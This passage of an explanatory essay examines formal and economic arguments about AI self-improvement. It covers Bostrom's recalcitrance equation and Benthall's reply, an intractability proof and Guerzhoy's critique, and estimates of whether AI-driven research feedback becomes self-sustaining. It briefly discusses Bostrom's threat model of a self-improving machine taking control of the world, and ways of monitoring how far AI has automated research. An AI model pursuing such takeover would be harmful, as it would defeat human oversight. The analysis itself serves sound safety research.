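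The proof may also assume that forklifts never get in each other's way. This is nearly true of two forklifts in a large building, but false of fifty. So the assumptions have to hold approximately for the systems the conclusion is about, not just for smaller or simpler ones.

If the theorem sets a limit, the limit should fall within the range that matters. No forklift can travel faster than light, but that limit would help a warehouse manager plan only if forklifts were already close to it.

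It should also be possible to measure something that would count against the model. When a simple program matched people on an interactive test in 2011, the experimenters took the result as evidence against their own test. It is harder to see what could count against a ranking by universal intelligence, since its defenders can blame any odd result on the choice of reference machine.

A valid proof can fail all five checks, because they concern the step from the proof to the world.

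### Benthall's argument about prediction

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine might improve its own intelligence so quickly that it could take control of the world. In his model, intelligence $I$ grows at a rate equal to the effort that goes into improving it, $O$, divided by the system's resistance to improvement, $R$, which he calls *recalcitrance*:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}.$$

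If a more intelligent system puts proportionally more effort into improving itself and $R$ stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall (2015) objects in *Don't Fear the Reaper* that $R$ may grow too, since a system will probably make the easy improvements first. Suppose $O$ is $2I+1$. If $R$ stays at 1, the growth rate is 21 when intelligence is 10 and 2,001 when it is 1,000. If $R$ is $I+1$, the growth rate is about 1.9 when intelligence is 10 and just under 2 when it is 1,000, so there is no explosion.

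Bostrom gives no units for these quantities, so the equation can't show which case is realistic. Benthall therefore looks at one ability, prediction, which he considers essential to intelligence. He argues that if a system can't easily improve its predictions by changing itself, there will be no autonomous intelligence explosion.

He models prediction with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis $H$ after some data $D$:

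$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(D)}.$$

Suppose the warehouse program thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that aisle 12 is blocked. A sensor then gives an alarm, as it does 90 per cent of the time when the aisle is blocked and 10 per cent of the time when it is clear. The probability that the aisle is blocked rises to

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9} = 0.5.$$

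Benthall considers four ways to improve such a prediction. If the program uses a rough approximation and gets 40 per cent, it can calculate more accurately, up to the exact answer. It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It can replace its *prior*, the initial estimate of 10 per cent, but without evidence about aisles the new number is only another guess. Finally, it can get more data. If a second, independent sensor of the same quality also gave an alarm, the probability would rise to 90 per cent.

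The amount of data has no fixed limit, but a program can't create data by rewriting itself. Benthall concludes that to predict better, a system mainly needs better data and faster hardware, both of which depend on its environment and may get harder to obtain. He recommends worrying less about self-modifying programs and more about who controls data and computing hardware. He admits that this is "not a decisive argument" against an intelligence explosion.

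His argument does best on the last check. Researchers can measure whether improvements get harder to find. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) cites a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that found declining research productivity across many industries.

It does worst on the check about the range of the limit, because he shows that perfect calculation is a limit but not how close any system is to it. For one aisle and one alarm, a pocket calculator reaches the limit. For a whole warehouse, where thousands of events affect one another, exact calculation is impractical, so a program could improve for a long time before it got close. Solomonoff's ideal predictor calculates perfectly over all computable hypotheses, and if improvement stops there, it stops far above human ability.

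AlphaZero shows how much a system can improve without outside data. On Benthall's analysis, it could improve only by calculating better or faster with what it had, and that was enough for it to beat Stockfish. Speed can come from better algorithms as well as faster hardware. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that better algorithms cut the computing needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Those gains show that the methods of 2019 were far from the limit, but they aren't evidence that a machine could do the same alone, because people made them with the help of many experiments.

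Some limits are close to current performance. A *kernel* is a short routine that does a basic calculation on a chip. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if kernels run at 50 per cent efficiency, their speed can at most double. A similar figure for prediction as a whole would make Benthall's conclusion much stronger.

The argument also moves from prediction to overall ability. If prediction stopped improving, a system might still get better at planning, and its overall ability could keep rising. The reassuring growth rate also depends on how fast effort grows. If a more intelligent system can also run more copies of itself, $O$ might grow like $I^2$, and growth would be exponential again even though improvements kept getting harder. *From Grind to Grasp* describes a similar pattern in the history of technology, where progress can speed up while each improvement takes more work, because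 more people work in parallel and share results through writing, printing and digital networks.

The part of the argument about data is stronger, because a closed system can't learn new facts about the outside world by rewriting itself. But this limit applies only to isolated programs, and Bostrom's machine could install a sensor.

### A proof that nobody can learn human-like AI from data

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a more recent argument about training. They accept that human thinking is a form of computation but deny that engineers could reproduce it from data in any realistic amount of time. They offer a proof that the task is *intractable*, meaning that no method can do it in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. For a problem of size $n = 100$, a method that needs $n^2$ steps takes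 10,000, while one that needs $2^n$ takes about $10^{30}$.

The engineer in their thought experiment, Dr Ingenia, works in ideal conditions. Ingenia can collect as many examples as necessary of what people do in different situations. The data contain no errors, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including those nobody has invented yet. A program that behaves like a human certainly exists, and Ingenia only has to find one that does slightly better than chance.

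In the formal version, a situation $s$ is a string of $n$ bits, $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, and $B_s$ contains the behaviours that people might display in $s$. Ingenia wants a program $A$, no longer than some limit $K$, such that

$$\Pr\bigl[A(s) \in B_s\bigr] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n).$$

The fraction is the chance that a behaviour picked at random would be human-like. The margin $\epsilon(n)$ can be small, but it mustn't shrink too quickly as situations get longer. Ingenia may also fail most of the time, as long as the chance of success doesn't shrink too quickly.

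The proof uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance.

1. The puzzle provides a source of questions with yes-or-no answers. Either some short, efficient program answers all of them correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to say which.
2. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this puzzle is intractable. (Like most such results, this relies on the widely held but unproved assumption that some problems with quickly checkable answers have no quick solution.)
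3. Suppose that Ingenia had a fast learning method. We could give it the puzzle's data, treating the questions as situations and the answers as behaviours, and test the resulting program on fresh questions.
4. After enough repetitions, we would know the answer to the puzzle. If the best program beat guessing, a perfect program would almost certainly exist, and if it didn't, there would almost certainly be none. We would have solved an intractable puzzle quickly, which is impossible, so Ingenia has no such method.

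Van Rooij and colleagues reject the claim that human-level AI will inevitably arrive soon. They call any AI system built in the near future a "decoy" that may look human but behaves differently from people in an enormous number of situations, and they warn cognitive scientists against treating such systems as models of the mind.

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the error is in the third step. Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, but the puzzle's data can come from any process that a computer can sample quickly, including one that scrambles its answers with a cryptographic function. A method might learn human conversation and chess moves but fail on the scrambled answers. We couldn't then use it to solve the puzzle, so there would be no contradiction.

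Guerzhoy uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to show how much this matters. We can replace human behaviour with ImageNet's labels throughout the proof without changing the mathematics. The proof would then establish that no machine can learn to label these photographs in a reasonable time, although neural networks have done so. The same substitution would rule out learning to tell dark pictures from light ones.

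So the proof shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern an efficient program could produce, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to a familiar one about logic problems. Deciding whether a list of logical conditions can all be true together is intractable in general but easy if each condition mentions at most two variables, so one has to examine a particular list to show that it is hard.

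Van Rooij and colleagues present their result as a lower bound, but we don't know whether the real task is at least as hard as Ingenia's. Perfect data and unlimited choice of method make Ingenia's task easier than a real engineer's, but having to learn from arbitrary data makes it harder, so we don't know in which direction the idealisation errs overall.

A defender of the proof could say that human behaviour is almost arbitrary, since a person with pen and paper can follow any set of instructions. Guerzhoy doubts that people follow arbitrary algorithms in their heads, and adds that learning might become easier if the data included the notes they make on paper. A person could also encrypt messages with a secret random key. No machine or human could learn to predict the results without seeing the key, so a machine's failure to do so wouldn't make it less human-like.

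The formal definition of human-likeness also admits trivial programs. Suppose each behaviour is a string of 100 bits, which gives about $10^{30}$ possible behaviours. Even if a billion of them would be appropriate in a given situation, a random string would be appropriate only about once in $10^{21}$ tries. If people might answer "I don't know" in one situation out of a hundred, a program that always gives this answer does vastly better than chance, however long the descriptions of situations become. The program is therefore human-like by the formal definition, and nobody needs a learning method to find it. Van Rooij and colleagues chose a weak requirement so that their result would also cover stricter ones, but for real human behaviour the requirement seems to be so weak that finding a program that meets it is easy.

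Intractability also describes how the work grows as $n$ increases without limit, while human lives and conversations are finite. Van Rooij and colleagues hold that situations of realistic complexity already need astronomical resources, but the theorem doesn't specify the length at which this happens.

They do make a testable prediction that careful tests will reveal differences between AI systems and people, and they cite several studies in which this happened. But they also tell anyone who finds an AI system very human-like that "you are not testing it critically enough". If a system's success is always taken as evidence that the test was inadequate, no result can count against the theory.

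Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is tractable to learn. He thinks a proof of intractability would need at least an exact description of human-like behaviour. It would also have to account for *inductive bias*, a learning method's built-in preference for some patterns over others. Convolutional neural networks, for example, learn images easily because the networks' structure suits images. Nobody has shown that a similar bias can't exist for human behaviour.

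### How laboratories and economists measure self-improvement

The Kolmogorov complexity argument fails because its conclusion is about ability, but it only establishes a limit on complexity. Alexander's theorem holds for ordinal height, but it has little bearing on practical ability and applies only when the creator is certain that its product is truthful.

People who measure self-improvement in AI companies mostly use other definitions. The loosest counts any technology that contributes to its own improvement. Cunningham and colleagues object that this covers almost every technology in history, since even a hammer can help to build a better hammer. At the other extreme, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve the term for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. *From Grind to Grasp* requires each system to help produce a successor that can make the next comparable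 improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. It also requires these gains to continue over a series of systems.

None of these definitions requires a program to rewrite its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) describes recursive improvement as a process that can involve AI agents, people, automated tests and computers working together. It adds that giving AI a larger part in research isn't enough to show that the process will sustain itself.

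This distinction affects how we should read Anthropic's figures. One of its thresholds, a sustained twofold acceleration in progress attributable to AI, concerns speed, while its index of research concerns who does the work. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. This figure is self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

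The two measures can differ. If Claude finished its 26 per cent of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, a project would take 74 per cent of the original time, a speed-up of only about 1.35 times. Claude might also speed up work that people lead, so the real acceleration could be higher, but we can't tell from the index alone.

Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing stayed fixed. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*. In their model, more efficient algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help researchers find more efficient algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if

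$$r \cdot \varepsilon_{R,C} \cdot \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

Here $r$ is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 per cent. The other two terms measure how strongly capability ($C$) increases research effort ($R$) and how strongly algorithmic efficiency ($A$) increases capability. The measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

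They estimate that $r$ is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the main research inputs both roughly tripled each year. They put $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ at about 6.5, so tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the index. The condition therefore holds if each additional point raises research effort by at least 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so for the condition to hold, switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15 per cent more productive.

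To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start with February 2025, when studies had not established that AI sped up engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the Claude model of that time. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, and

$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09,$$

or 9 per cent per point. Multiplying the three terms gives about 0.6. Roughly speaking, a 10 per cent gain in efficiency leads to another 6 per cent, then 3.6 per cent, and so on, and the whole series adds up to 25 per cent. The feedback makes progress faster, but it isn't strong enough to keep progress accelerating by itself.

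This estimate is very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, and they cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be only 4 per cent per point. On the other hand, an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. If productivity had doubled over just the last four points, the gain over those points would be 19 per cent per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

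They also discuss how the feedback could weaken. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. However good AI becomes at this, the total cost can at most fall by half. Better algorithms may also need more computing before they help. In an extreme version of this idea, capability is

$$C = \min(A, T) \cdot T,$$

where $T$ is the amount of computing available for training. If $T$ is 100, raising $A$ from 10 to 100 multiplies capability by ten, but raising it from 100 to a million changes nothing. Data from the companies could show whether anything like this is happening. Cunningham and colleagues list the figures they would like companies to publish, such as how much they spend on people, experiments and AI labour. They also suggest measuring the effect of more capable models on productivity in a randomised trial.

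The model still needs to be checked for what its quantities measure. Research on algorithms may depend on narrow skills that are easy to test, such as making a program run faster. AI could then keep getting better at AI research while improving much less at other work. Faster growth in algorithmic efficiency would therefore not show that machines were becoming more intelligent in general.

The AI companies' systems are not closed. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training leading models, and that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other work outside final training runs. Even if we draw the system's boundary around the company's computers and count those experiments as internal calculations, like AlphaZero's games, researchers still choose what to try, customers supply new data, and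 revenue pays for more chips. Even self-sustaining acceleration assumes only that these inputs stop growing. Mahoney's definition allows no outside information, so a theorem about systems that satisfy it doesn't apply to an AI company.

### Endpoints and rates of progress

Genewein and colleagues use the theory more cautiously. They use AIXI as an endpoint for progress beyond human level, but base their forecasts on measurements. They estimate that each year computing per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5, hardware investment by 2.5, and algorithmic efficiency by 3. Together, these multiply effective computing by about 11 a year, which they round down to 10. If that continued for a decade, effective computing would grow by a factor of ten billion.

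They don't know how much capability this would bring. If each further gain in capability needs several times as much computing as the last, exponential growth in computing produces only steady progress. If AI also speeds up AI research, progress could be faster than exponential. Solomonoff discussed this possibility in 1985. A simple example is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x^2, \qquad x(t) = \frac{1}{1-t},$$

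where a quantity that starts at 1 reaches 2 at time 0.5, 10 at time 0.9 and 100 at time 0.99, and would become infinite at time 1.

Genewein and colleagues don't expect any real system to follow this curve to its end. In finite systems, shortages and other obstacles usually slow growth long before that, producing an S-shaped curve. They say the point where this slowing begins in AI research is unknown, and they recommend monitoring how much of that research AI has automated. AIXI can't help locate that point because it has unlimited computing power from the start and never needs to build a successor.
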